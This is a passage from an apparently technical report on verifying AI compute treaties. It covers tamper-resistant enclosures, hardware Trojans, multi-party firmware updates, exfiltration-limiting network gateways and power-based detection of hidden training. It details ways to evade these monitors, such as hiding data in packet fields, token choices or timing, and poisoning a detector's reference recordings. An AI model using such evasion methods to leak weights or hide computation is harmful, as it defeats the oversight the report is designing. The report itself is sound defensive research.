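The cheapest protection, which nuclear inspectors already use, is a seal that nobody can remove without leaving a mark, watched around the clock by a camera. Petrie and Aarne think both would be fairly simple to adapt, partly because data centres already have cameras, but they add that some Cold War seals are apparently breakable. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) suggests a seal that is harder to fake, in which clear resin full of reflective particles surrounds the electronics. Inspectors record where the particles lie, so anyone who cuts into the resin has to put them all back to avoid detection.

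Even mediocre seals can protect a large cluster. If the example developer tampers with 140 of its 1,400 racks, an inspector who checks 30 racks at random has a 96 percent chance of picking at least one that was tampered with. If the inspector notices only half of the broken seals, the chance of catching the developer falls to 79 percent, but checking 59 racks raises it to 95 percent. The same seals do little to stop a thief, who may need to open only one rack.

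A seal also reveals tampering only when somebody inspects it, whereas a sensor can react at once. The usual sensor is a mesh, a thin conductor folded back and forth through the wall of the enclosure. A circuit measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill breaks the conductor.

Radio can protect a larger space without wrapping it in wire. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022) describes a system in which one antenna inside a metal case transmits a signal and another records how it arrives after bouncing around the interior. The received signal depends on the case and its contents, so the system raises an alarm if it changes too much. *Anti-Tamper Radio* reports tests in which a machine pushed needles into the case. Under ideal conditions, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. In a running server, a needle had to be 1 millimetre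 thick and 40 millimetres inside to be detected reliably. A designer would therefore have to keep the monitor and its wiring well away from the walls.

Petrie and Aarne point out that these tests used only metal probes. The original design also assumed that nobody could predict how tampering would change the signal, but *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) argues that a determined attacker might copy or simulate the protected environment to find out. The example developer wouldn't need to build a copy, because it owns 1,400 nearly identical racks. The paper's remedy is a panel inside the case that lets the system change how the signal is reflected, which makes the effect of tampering harder to predict.

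Skilled attackers can get in by methods that neither a mesh nor a radio would necessarily detect, so Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches and temperature. They would spread the sensors out, let each one trigger the response on its own, and run them from a battery when the power is off.

### Keys that depend on the enclosure

An enclosure can also protect a key without a battery. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a component whose tiny manufacturing differences produce a number that nobody can reproduce in another copy. If the mesh in the enclosure's wall serves as the PUF, the monitor measures the mesh whenever it starts up and calculates its secret key from the readings. Drilling through the wall while the power is off permanently changes those readings. The monitor then can't recover the key, so it can no longer sign certificates or decrypt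 its records.

This suits a treaty that only needs verification, since a monitor without its key produces no certificates, which the verifier will notice. But recalculating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running monitor. While in use, the key also passes through wires and registers that an attacker could read with a microscopic probe or a laser. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the parts so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF, and adding active sensors that respond within milliseconds.

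Losing the PUF key wouldn't stop the accelerator from computing. The designers could encrypt the accelerator's firmware with that key, so that the chip won't start without it. An attacker would then need an unencrypted copy of the firmware, but a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak one, and that copy would work on every chip.

### When the chip has to disable itself

Tamper evidence is enough for verification, but to protect the developer's secrets, the monitor has to erase its keys and data before a thief reaches them. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each device send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that the verifier can investigate any device that stops sending it and nobody puts a compromised device back into service.

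Enforcing a rule against a state that openly breaks the treaty requires permanently disabling the accelerator itself. One option is a set of capacitors that charge during normal operation and send a destructive voltage through the chip when the sensors detect a break-in. This requires no change to the accelerator die, so it could be added to existing machines. Another option is antifuses, tiny links that do not conduct until a high voltage permanently closes them. A chip designed to work only with thousands of them in a particular state would fail once the alarm changed them, but only the chip's designer could build them in. Dalrymple's talk *flexHEG* (2025) describes a design with the antifuses buried between layers of PUFs that generate the keys for the memory.

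Physically destroying the chip is also possible, but the method is hardly ready for a data centre. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) reports trials on an old NVIDIA P100 in which some explosive arrangements pulverised the chip and others left it intact. Containment that would make such a device safe to ship and install is still future work.

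A false alarm does more damage when the response to tampering is stronger. Bunnie Studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security* warns that a false trigger in a device that erases its own keys could destroy a fortune in cryptocurrency. In the example, if each accelerator had its own enclosure, with one false alarm per enclosure per century, the developer would lose 1,000 accelerators a year. Many false alarms could also happen at once. Sensors that detect sudden temperature changes might trip in hundreds of racks when a cooling pump fails.

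The enclosure should respond to tampering by erasing its keys, not by destroying the accelerator, unless the treaty has to hold against a party that openly abandons it. An inspector can check the device and register a new key after an erasure, but a destroyed accelerator can't be restored.

### What certified devices show

Banks and governments have used tamper-responsive enclosures for decades to protect small cryptographic processors. The American standard for these devices, FIPS 140, has four security levels. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale at the highest level, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers broke an older IBM model.

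The record is encouraging, but it doesn't show what a state could do. Petrie and Aarne judge that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. To control a tenth of the example cluster, an attacker would have to open 10,000 single-accelerator enclosures. This would cost $100 million at $10,000 each, which a government could easily afford, but $10 billion at $1 million each.

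Manufacturers also keep their defences secret. That makes sense when the customer is a bank, but not under a treaty, because a rival government can hardly rely on an enclosure whose workings it is not allowed to examine. If it is allowed to examine them, the developer's government will presumably want to do so as well.

At least one company, TamperSec, is trying to bring such protection to AI hardware. A recruiting post by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong describes enclosures that use sensor layers and conductive traces to prevent changes to AI chips, even at the scale of nanometres. The post gives no test results, so it shows only what the company hopes to sell. Such enclosures should find customers, since the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for accelerators that protect a model even under physical attack, and Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance anyway to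 keep their model weights safe. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a basic tamper-evident enclosure for existing accelerators would take two to ten person-years to develop.

### Getting the heat out

A cryptographic processor can sit inside a sealed enclosure because it produces little heat. But an NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts and needs a cooling plate. Its enclosure can either pass between the chip and the plate or surround them both.

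If it passes between them, all the heat has to go through the protective layer. The resulting temperature difference is:

difference = power × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area)

A mesh layer 0.1 millimetres thick over a B200's two dies would cover roughly 16 square centimetres of silicon. Ordinary plastic film, the kind used in flexible circuits, conducts about 0.3 watts per metre per degree. If the layer were made of it, the chip would have to run 250 °C hotter than the cooling plate, which would destroy the chip. With aluminium nitride, a ceramic that conducts heat several hundred times better, the difference would be about half a degree. The mesh would therefore have to be built into a thin ceramic or something similar, and survive being clamped under the plate.

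If the enclosure also surrounds the cooling plate, the coolant has to pass through the enclosure wall. The 72 accelerators in a rack produce 86 kilowatts of heat. Removing this heat with water that warms by 10 °C takes about two litres per second. At a flow speed of two metres per second, the pipe has to be 3.6 centimetres wide, which is a large opening in a wall meant to keep out a needle.

Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to cool the enclosure while keeping tools out. Coolant could flow through a barrier that lets liquid pass but not tools. Air could pass through a metal foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, while a radio sensor monitors the foam's shape. The neatest solution keeps the inner liquid in a closed loop and passes only heat to a second loop outside, so no fluid has to cross the boundary. This design needs an extra heat exchanger and probably a pump inside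 the sealed space, which could fail.

MIRI proposes something much cruder, a sheet-metal enclosure around a group of eight racks. Pipes, cables and air enter through conduits with at least two right-angle bends, and technicians enter through doors. The enclosure is meant mainly to block hidden radio signals, and it relies on guards and inspections to prevent tampering. MIRI estimates that the parts for the full set of defences, including the enclosure, would cost less than 1 percent of the cluster's cost.

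### Opening a sealed rack for repairs

Accelerators fail often enough to make permanent sealing difficult. The best-known figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3, on hardware that is now a few generations old. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one per 50,000 GPU-hours. A rack of 72 accelerators runs for 630,000 GPU-hours a year, so at that rate it would have 12 or 13 interruptions. Meta traced 78 percent of its interruptions to hardware, which implies about ten hardware failures per rack per year.

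Not all of these failures require opening the rack. Some go away after a restart, and technicians could replace cables, power supplies and network parts without breaking the seal if the designers put them outside it. The important number is how many failures permanently disable something inside. It can't be determined from the Llama 3 figures, so the table shows three possibilities for a rack that stays sealed for three years, about as long as a chip remains useful for frontier work. The table counts only accelerators and assumes that they fail independently.

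| Share of hardware failures that permanently disable an accelerator | Accelerators lost in three years | Spares needed for a 95% chance of never opening the rack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 of 72 | 6 |
| 50% | 13 of 72 | 19 |
| 100% | 24 of 72 | 31 |

Six spares would add about 9 percent to the number of accelerators the developer has to buy, more than the 5 percent extra cost that Petrie and Aarne thought regulation could justify. Nineteen would be far too expensive. Spares also work better in some machines than in others. In an NVL72 rack, every accelerator connects to central switches, so the others can keep working when one fails. Google arranges its TPUs in a grid, where traffic has to go around a dead chip.

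Smaller enclosures waste fewer working chips when an accelerator fails, at least if each enclosure holds only one. An attacker also has to break into more of them. The next table uses the 10 percent figure and assumes that the developer replaces a whole small enclosure as soon as one accelerator in it fails.

| What the enclosure holds | Enclosures in the example cluster | Accelerators replaced or kept as spares over three years | Enclosures to break to control 10,000 accelerators |
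|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 100,000 | 4% | 10,000 |
| One tray of four | 25,000 | 15% | 2,500 |
| One rack of 72, with six spares | 1,400 | 8% | 140 |

The tray enclosure wastes the most hardware because three working accelerators are lost each time one fails. The single-accelerator enclosure looks best on both measures, but it has to fit tightly around a particular chip and its cooling. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy, especially if they match standard rack dimensions.

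The largest possible enclosure is the data centre itself. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings that could protect models from the most advanced states using proven technology. The operators would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those limits might suit a finished model that answers questions for a government, but a developer that changes its training code every day would find them very hard to work under.

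One compromise would be to allow repairs under supervision. The example cluster would have roughly 1,000 hardware failures during its 28-day run, or 37 a day. If only a tenth of them required someone to open a rack, a small team of inspectors could attend the four or so openings a day. A stronger enclosure inside the rack could protect the monitor and its keys, and stay shut while technicians replaced an accelerator. Inspectors would still need to check the connection between the monitor and the accelerator afterwards, because a repair is a good opportunity to add a wire.

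### What the factory could hide

None of this helps if the monitor was already compromised when it arrived. Most companies that design advanced chips send the layout to a separate factory, called a foundry, and have to trust it to make the chip they designed. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) describes an attack called A2, in which the foundry adds a very small analogue circuit to a processor's finished layout. The circuit does nothing until the attacker triggers it, and then gives the attacker a lasting foothold in the processor's software. In a monitor, a hidden circuit of this kind, known as a hardware Trojan, could leak secrets to a rival or let the owner sign false certificates.

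Parties other than the foundry might also tamper with the chip. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) rates the severity of the threat when several dishonest parties cooperate to insert a Trojan. Collusion is reasonable to expect under a treaty because a government could pressure a designer, a foundry and a testing company at the same time.

An open design is a good start because anyone can study it for flaws. Ansari notes that the flexHEG proposals recommend building on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for the small security processor that a larger system trusts first. But a design shows only what the chip should contain, so somebody has to take chips apart to check what the factory made.

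Each side could choose monitors at random after delivery, take them to its own laboratory, strip them layer by layer and compare the circuits with the design. The number it has to destroy depends on how many are rigged:

| Rigged monitors, out of 100,000 | Monitors to destroy for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Destroying a few hundred monitors would cost little, so sampling protects well against the large-scale fraud needed to hide a forbidden run. It can't rule out one special chip meant to steal the weights. If the foundry changed the design itself, every chip would contain the Trojan and a single sample would be enough, provided the laboratory recognised it. The laboratory might not, because some Trojans change only the dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties, and leave the visible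 wiring unchanged. If a laboratory recognised only one rigged chip in ten, it would need about 300 samples instead of 29 to catch the 10,000 rigged chips.

Unlike destructive examination, X-rays leave the chip usable. Companies already use them to find counterfeit parts by comparing each part with a known good one. MIRI expects destructive examination to deter attackers because they can't know what a foreign laboratory will miss. It admits that this is an intuition and that it isn't sure whether the inspector or the attacker has the advantage.

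### Reprogrammable logic and several makers

The parties could also make it harder for a foundry to aim a Trojan at a particular function. If the monitor is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which its users configure after manufacture, they could prepare many configurations that behave identically but place the logic differently, and pick one at random for each device. A foundry that wanted to corrupt the signature check wouldn't know where on the chip it would be. However, FPGAs are slower and larger than fixed circuits, and the part that loads the configuration is fixed, so a foundry could still target it.

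Another approach is to buy monitors from several makers, run the same program on all of them in step and compare the outputs. Makers of safety-critical equipment already do this to catch faults. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and a two-thirds vote. To see why three might be better than two, suppose that each processor has a 10 percent chance of being rigged, independently of the others, and that rigged processors cooperate.

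| Arrangement | Chance that rigged chips can forge a verdict | Chance that rigged chips can block an honest one |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 10% | 10% |
| Two that must agree | 1% | 19% |
| Three with a majority vote | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Two processors give the best protection against forgery, but either maker's government could halt the cluster at any time. Three processors avoid that problem if the third maker is independent. With two rival blocs, finding such a maker may be harder than building the circuit. The three chips could also share a weakness if they came from one foundry or from the same flawed open design. The comparison protects only the verdict, but every processor also reads the developer's data, so each extra maker is another that might try to steal it. The limits on outgoing messages must therefore hold no matter which chip is rigged.

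Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed attacks and defences from chip design through manufacture and concluded that no single technique is sufficient. They recommend layers of defence, with the most thorough checks for the most critical chips, and neutral bodies that could verify manufacturing without exposing companies' secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites the survey in arguing against relying on one trusted component when the adversary is highly capable. The paper lists attacks including malicious circuit designs bought from outside suppliers and the substitution of a whole die inside the package, neither of which an update can repair once the chip is in use. It proposes a system that doesn't need a jointly trusted chip.

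For monitors that do need such trust, the layers complement one another fairly well. Destroying and inspecting randomly chosen chips guards against widespread rigging, using different makers guards against a Trojan that the laboratory can't recognise, and strict limits on outgoing data restrict what a lone rigged chip can leak if it gets past both. A monitor is also small compared with an accelerator, so this much scrutiny should be practical.

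### Updates that need several signatures

The monitor's software will need changes, if only to fix bugs, and whoever controls the updates controls the monitor. An ordinary device accepts any firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne would instead require signatures from k of n named parties. The monitor works through a short procedure:

1. It computes the hash of the new firmware.
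2. It checks each signature against that hash and the public key of an authorised party, ignoring strangers and duplicates.
3. It accepts the firmware once it has counted k valid signatures.

It should also refuse any version older than the one it has, or the owner could reinstall a version with a known flaw.

The number of signatures required, k, determines who holds a veto. Suppose there are seven signers, three from each of two rival blocs and one neutral. If k is five, neither bloc can pass an update without the other, even with the neutral signer's help, so each can block the repair of a flaw it is secretly exploiting. If k is four, a bloc and the neutral signer can pass a repair together, but they can also change the rules over the other bloc's objections. Petrie and Aarne would set different thresholds for different changes, such as a large majority for new firmware and a smaller one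 for adjusting a number within an agreed range. Urgent repairs are harder to classify in advance, because an update that fixes one flaw could introduce another.

An update could also change the rules for accepting updates. Dalrymple sees this as a way for an arrangement to start with one or a few countries and add more without new chips. He also wants some updates to be irreversible, so that the parties can permanently rule out certain uses of the mechanism.

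A party could also secretly sign a second version of an update. Anyone can prove that the party signed a given version by showing the signature, but ruling out a hidden second version would take evidence from every device that holds the party's signing key.

### Licences that expire

If the monitor only issues certificates, updates can be voluntary, because each certificate includes the version of the monitor that produced it and the verifier can reject certificates from old versions. Updates have to be mandatory for a monitor that enforces rules, since the owner could otherwise refuse an update that tightened them.

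An expiring licence stops an owner from running old firmware indefinitely. The accelerator runs only while it has a current licence, and each licence names the oldest firmware version it allows. An owner who refuses an update can ignore the new rules until the licence runs out, but then loses the use of the chip. A three-month licence would let the example developer finish its 28-day run under the old rules. Dalrymple would like to be able to change policies about every ten minutes, so that the system could also respond to an emergency.

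The monitor must distinguish new licences from old ones. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) uses a fresh random number that each licence must match, so an owner cannot reuse a recorded licence. But the number has to leave the chip, and the authority has to answer each chip separately. If the monitor has a reliable clock, the authority can instead broadcast one dated licence to all 100,000 chips. The broadcast could arrive through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so secrets could not leak out through the licence system. A counter of the chip's working cycles could replace the clock, but an owner could then leave chips idle and save their allowance for later.

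Licences also let the authority shut down a country's AI industry by refusing to renew them, and the same could happen if the authority lost its keys. Petrie and Aarne consider guarding against this with a fallback mode that nobody can revoke, in which the accelerators keep running at reduced speed. That speed is hard to set, because it must be high enough to protect the country but low enough not to weaken the treaty. If the fallback software had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation. A treaty that needs only verification should not use licences.

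### Cryptography that can be replaced

Updates, licences and certificates depend on signatures, and a signature method may not stay secure for as long as the hardware lasts. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, reported that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It named no algorithms, but said the weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

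The danger is greatest where the cryptographic method is built into the chip. In the off-switch design Ansari describes, thousands of blocks on each accelerator check licences with dedicated ECDSA circuits, and the factory permanently fixes the public keys in memory. This makes the blocks small and hard to tamper with. But if someone learned to forge ECDSA signatures, or stole the matching private key, they could write valid licences for every chip of that design, and the only remedy would be to replace the accelerators.

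Software is easier to change, unless the broken method is the one that checks updates. An attacker who can forge signatures can also sign a malicious update, which the monitor cannot distinguish from a genuine repair. The permanent start-up code should therefore require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, such as ML-DSA and a method that relies only on hashes. If one fails, the other keeps attackers out while the parties replace the broken one. Hash-based signatures are large and slow, but that hardly matters for updates that arrive every few months. Petrie and Aarne point to the company zeroRISC, which has developed a quantum-resistant start-up check for OpenTitan. Dalrymple advises building the best available post-quantum circuits into the hardware from the start, because they may become necessary during the hardware's lifetime.

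The monitors' own signing keys need a backup too. If the signature method is broken, a monitor can't use its old key to authenticate a new one, because an attacker could do the same. Inspectors would then have to visit 100,000 devices and register each new key by hand. It would be far easier to give every monitor a second key pair at the factory, for a different signature method, and register both public keys with the verifier before delivery.

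## Checking the monitor from outside the chip

If somebody copies a monitor's signing key or rigs the monitor in the factory, its certificates still carry valid signatures. To catch this, an inspector needs evidence from outside the monitor, such as the site's network cables, power supply or staff. Ansari raises a similar worry about flexHEG, in which a single processor between the accelerator and the outside world is easier to harden physically but is also a single point of failure.

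A separate source of evidence also makes cheating riskier. Suppose a developer can fool the monitor nine times out of ten and a power sensor seven times out of ten. If the two fail independently, the developer fools both only 63 percent of the time.

Some researchers would start with outside evidence alone and add on-chip monitors later, if at all. Outside evidence might be enough to enforce a rule that a data centre may run only approved models, but it would be much less convincing as proof that a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

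### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the options into six layers. In principle, each layer should be able to verify an agreement by itself, so a verifier that uses several has a backup if one fails.

| Layer | Evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | Signed records of what the chip ran | The most direct view of the work | The verifier may not trust the chip's maker, and flawed chips may need replacing |
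| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Works with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic emissions | Works with existing chips | Imprecise, and needs trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Simple and well established | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
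| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Simple and well established | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Informants, hacking, intercepted messages | May work without the developer's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues count only features built into the AI chip as on-chip. They classify flexHEG as a network tap because its monitor is a separate device that intercepts the accelerator's data. They would pair analogue sensors with reruns of the declared work, since a sensor can show how busy a chip was but not whether the developer described the work truthfully.

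The three layers that rely on people need no new technology and could start first. Two studies from 2026 show the progress made on the other two off-chip layers. One designs a network tap for the edge of a data centre, and the other measures the current a GPU draws.

### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Naci Cankaya, Jakub Kryś and colleagues start from the idea that a secretly trained model is of limited use if it can never leave the data centre. They propose a gateway on every link between the data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the original data. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the developer must bring the matching data to a sealed facility that repeats the computation behind it.

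As with the monitor, each side worries that the other has rigged the device. Cankaya and colleagues let each side bring its own processors and watch the other's, so the two sides don't need a chip they both trust.

The developer can check what the verifier's processor sends by using passive optical splitters. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two optical fibres, so that light entering one fibre comes out of both. The splitter contains no electronics or software, so both sides can inspect it. The verifier's processor sends its hashes through a splitter that gives the developer an identical copy. The developer calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares the two sets, so it will find anything else the processor has sent.

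The traffic leaving the data centre needs cleaning too, because every network packet has fields that the sender can fill in freely. One is the port number, which helps computers tell their connections apart. A sender that chooses between ports 5000 and 5001 transmits one hidden bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections per second. The gateway therefore overwrites these fields. The new values must be random, because outsiders could hijack the connections if they were predictable. But if one side chose the values by itself, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides choose them together, much as the monitor and the developer can when signing a certificate. Each side's device commits to a random value before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two values bit by bit and writes the result into the next field.

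The result is random as long as at least one side chose honestly. The devices prepare these values in bulk beforehand, so packets don't have to wait for them. Each side also watches the outgoing traffic through a splitter to confirm that the gateway used the right value.

Packet timing can also carry a message, so the gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. The number of packets in each interval can still carry information. A 100-gigabit link can carry up to 625,000 small packets in 10 milliseconds, so the choice of number can convey about 19 bits per interval, or roughly 20 megabytes a day. The order in which packets from different connections leave could convey far more. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore fix both the order and the number of packets per connection. The developer re-times the hashes in the same way before they reach the verifier. The verifier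 uses another splitter to check that the developer hasn't changed them.

Someone who has the hash of a short message can also easily identify the message by guessing, because a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of only about 200,000. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single chip as fast as Bitcoin-mining hardware could identify any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens per message, or hashing many packets together.

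### The leak in the model's answers

The largest remaining leak is in the answers, which the gateway passes on unchanged. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. If both sides know the seed for the random numbers, an auditor can repeat the draw. But rounding differences occasionally produce a different token, so the auditor has to tolerate some mismatches. A dishonest developer can use that tolerance to choose tokens that encode a hidden message.

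Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaks about 0.1 bit per token, compared with about 17 bits if the developer could choose tokens freely. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At 40 megabits per second, a 1 TB model could leave the site in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is answering queries and that the developer controls all the answers. The example developer's 100,000 accelerators would need a little over nine days to send out a 2 TB model. Faking hardware failures at believable moments would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

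The remedy is to make inference exactly reproducible, so that the auditor has no mismatches to tolerate. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that common inference software already gives repeatable results without slower settings, if the auditor has the right information about the original run. MIRI's system overview lists what the developer would have to record: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was split across chips, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes a single number.

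The auditor doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya reproduced the results of several NVIDIA GPU models in software, bit for bit. The emulator is a proof of concept that nobody has yet optimised for speed, but an auditor who checks only a small sample can accept a slow one. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also set a precedent for large commercial models by publishing software that makes a model's results independent of the batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed.

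### What the gateway can't detect

The gateway limits what leaves the site but not what the chips compute, so a developer could train a forbidden model, keep it in the building and send out only its most valuable conclusions. An idea for a better training method might fit in a few thousand bits, and even the faked failures could carry that much within days. The gateway also does not limit hidden messages coming in, such as instructions buried in a customer's question.

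Monitoring the gateway would do little to establish the example developer's total computation. If the developer secretly gave every rack a quarter more training examples per cycle, the finished model would be the same size and would leave through the gateway as an ordinary declared file. Only replaying some of the training or measuring the work behind the gateway would reveal the extra computation.

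Taps inside the cluster could provide more evidence, but training makes them hard to install. MIRI explains that a group of a few hundred accelerators can answer queries while exchanging little data with the rest of the site, so a tap around the group has little to record. In training, either the boundary has to surround the whole cluster or the taps have to record gradients on the fastest links. Those links carry so much data that the taps would probably have to sample it, and engineers are still testing whether optical splitters work reliably at such speeds.

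Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, far below the 100 gigabits of a typical link at a data centre's edge. But most of the parts exist. Stock exchanges use programmable taps to record trades, and other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at full network speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

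Storing a year of answers from 100,000 GPUs looks affordable. Under deliberately wasteful assumptions, they would fill 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, which is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. It is harder to ensure that data has no other route out of the building, so the verifier would still need guards and sensors around the site, as at a sealed replay facility.

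### Measuring a GPU's supply current

A current sensor responds to the work inside the chip but can't show what leaves the building. The developer's software can reset or forge the chip's own counters, but it can't access an external sensor coil around a power cable.

Kimpson tested this on one NVIDIA H200 NVL. The coil measured changes in current on the GPU's auxiliary power cable about 200,000 times a second, for 23.4 hours in total. At different times, the GPU was idle, trained a small language model with 168 million weights, ran that model to answer prompts, or did work unrelated to AI.

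The earlier study *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* also used a current probe, but taught its classifier with labelled examples of training. Kimpson's detector learned only from recordings of permitted work, in which the chip sat idle, read prompts or wrote answers. It scores each five-second window of current by how unusual it is compared with those recordings. The alarm threshold is the score that 5 percent of windows exceed in a separate set of recordings of permitted work. The advantage under a treaty is that the verifier doesn't have to guess in advance how a developer might disguise training.

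Kimpson tried five evasion strategies. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including the disguised training. In a continuous test, it raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with episodes lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began. For the other 141, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

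The detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none in the remaining half hour of inference, which was too short to rule out a true rate as high as six an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour across the example cluster, so inspectors could investigate only a small sample.

An alarm means only that the work differs from what the developer declared. When the GPU ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the detector was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions before anyone alleges a violation.

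### When the reference recording is wrong

The check depends on reference recordings of permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the developer's own chips. Kimpson distinguishes two ways a bad reference can ruin the check. One is that the verifier leaves out a permitted activity, but the false alarms would quickly reveal that mistake. A detector that had learned only what a model writing answers looks like was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the GPU was idle.

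A silent failure is much more dangerous. If the developer runs some training while the verifier records the reference, the detector treats training as normal. The threshold is the level that 5 percent of the recorded windows exceed, so if training makes up 5 percent of those windows, the threshold can rise to the level of training itself. Adding 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to 28 minutes of threshold recordings made the detector miss every window of the hardest disguise. The detector raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so it appeared to be working well.

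An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson used idle time to set the threshold but left idle time out of the examples of normal work, the detector missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms.

Running known training and checking whether the detector flags it would expose the honest mistake, because that detector flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training. It wouldn't expose the 90-second trick, after which the detector still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training and missed only disguised training. The test therefore has to use training that resembles the permitted work as closely as a cheater's would.

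Kimpson advises the verifier to witness the recording of the reference under conditions that prevent the developer from training, and to spread the recording over several days. In a rough test, a reference from a single session flagged 29 percent of the same kind of inference on other days. A frontier company serves many models under constantly changing loads, so it would need a far larger reference, and Kimpson did not test how the required resources would grow.

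The evasion strategies also didn't adapt to the detector, and the study left out the disguise that had worked best against earlier classifiers. It tested one small model on one GPU, a much smaller scale than a training run shared across 100,000 accelerators. The results are a good reason to run a larger trial, but they don't yet show that the method would work against a state.

### How much computation a power meter can rule out

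Recognising training is a different task from adding up FLOP, and power is a poor guide to the total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation a perfect power meter would fail to exclude. The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. On the NVIDIA A100s they tested, a 16-bit operation took anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the numbers involved. A developer could do its declared work cheaply, let the verifier assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else:

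hidden operations = (uncertainty in the declared work's energy + uncertainty in the overhead) ÷ energy per hidden operation

The overhead is the power the chip uses for anything other than calculations. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

The table gives the result as a share of everything the machine could have computed in the declared format. Each row adds an assumption to the ones above it. The last column applies the same formula to the 28-day example run at 40 percent use, assuming its accelerators behave like A100s.

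| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't exclude, worst case | Hidden operations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Power use and the declared number format | 116% of capacity | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| The declared work's energy cost, from rerunning it | 34% | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the model layers tested | 7.1% | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| The overhead is that of a chip in use | 5.9% | 1.2 × 10^25 |

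The first figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster 8-bit format. It is an upper limit that a real cheat may not reach. When Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of honest and dishonest runs, with both runs in a pair using the same energy, the dishonest runs hid up to 41 percent of the machine's capacity.

The example developer's declared total is only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP below the limit. Even the most favourable row leaves room for more than three times that amount, so a power meter couldn't confirm that the run had stayed below 10^26. The lower three rows also can't be achieved yet, because the verifier would need to know the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing it independently is ready for use.

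A meter on the whole building's supply might still reveal that training is under way. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rise and fall in power as accelerators alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. The best of eight disguises hid training in most five-minute readings, but with a full day of readings the method still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computation to produce an equally good model.

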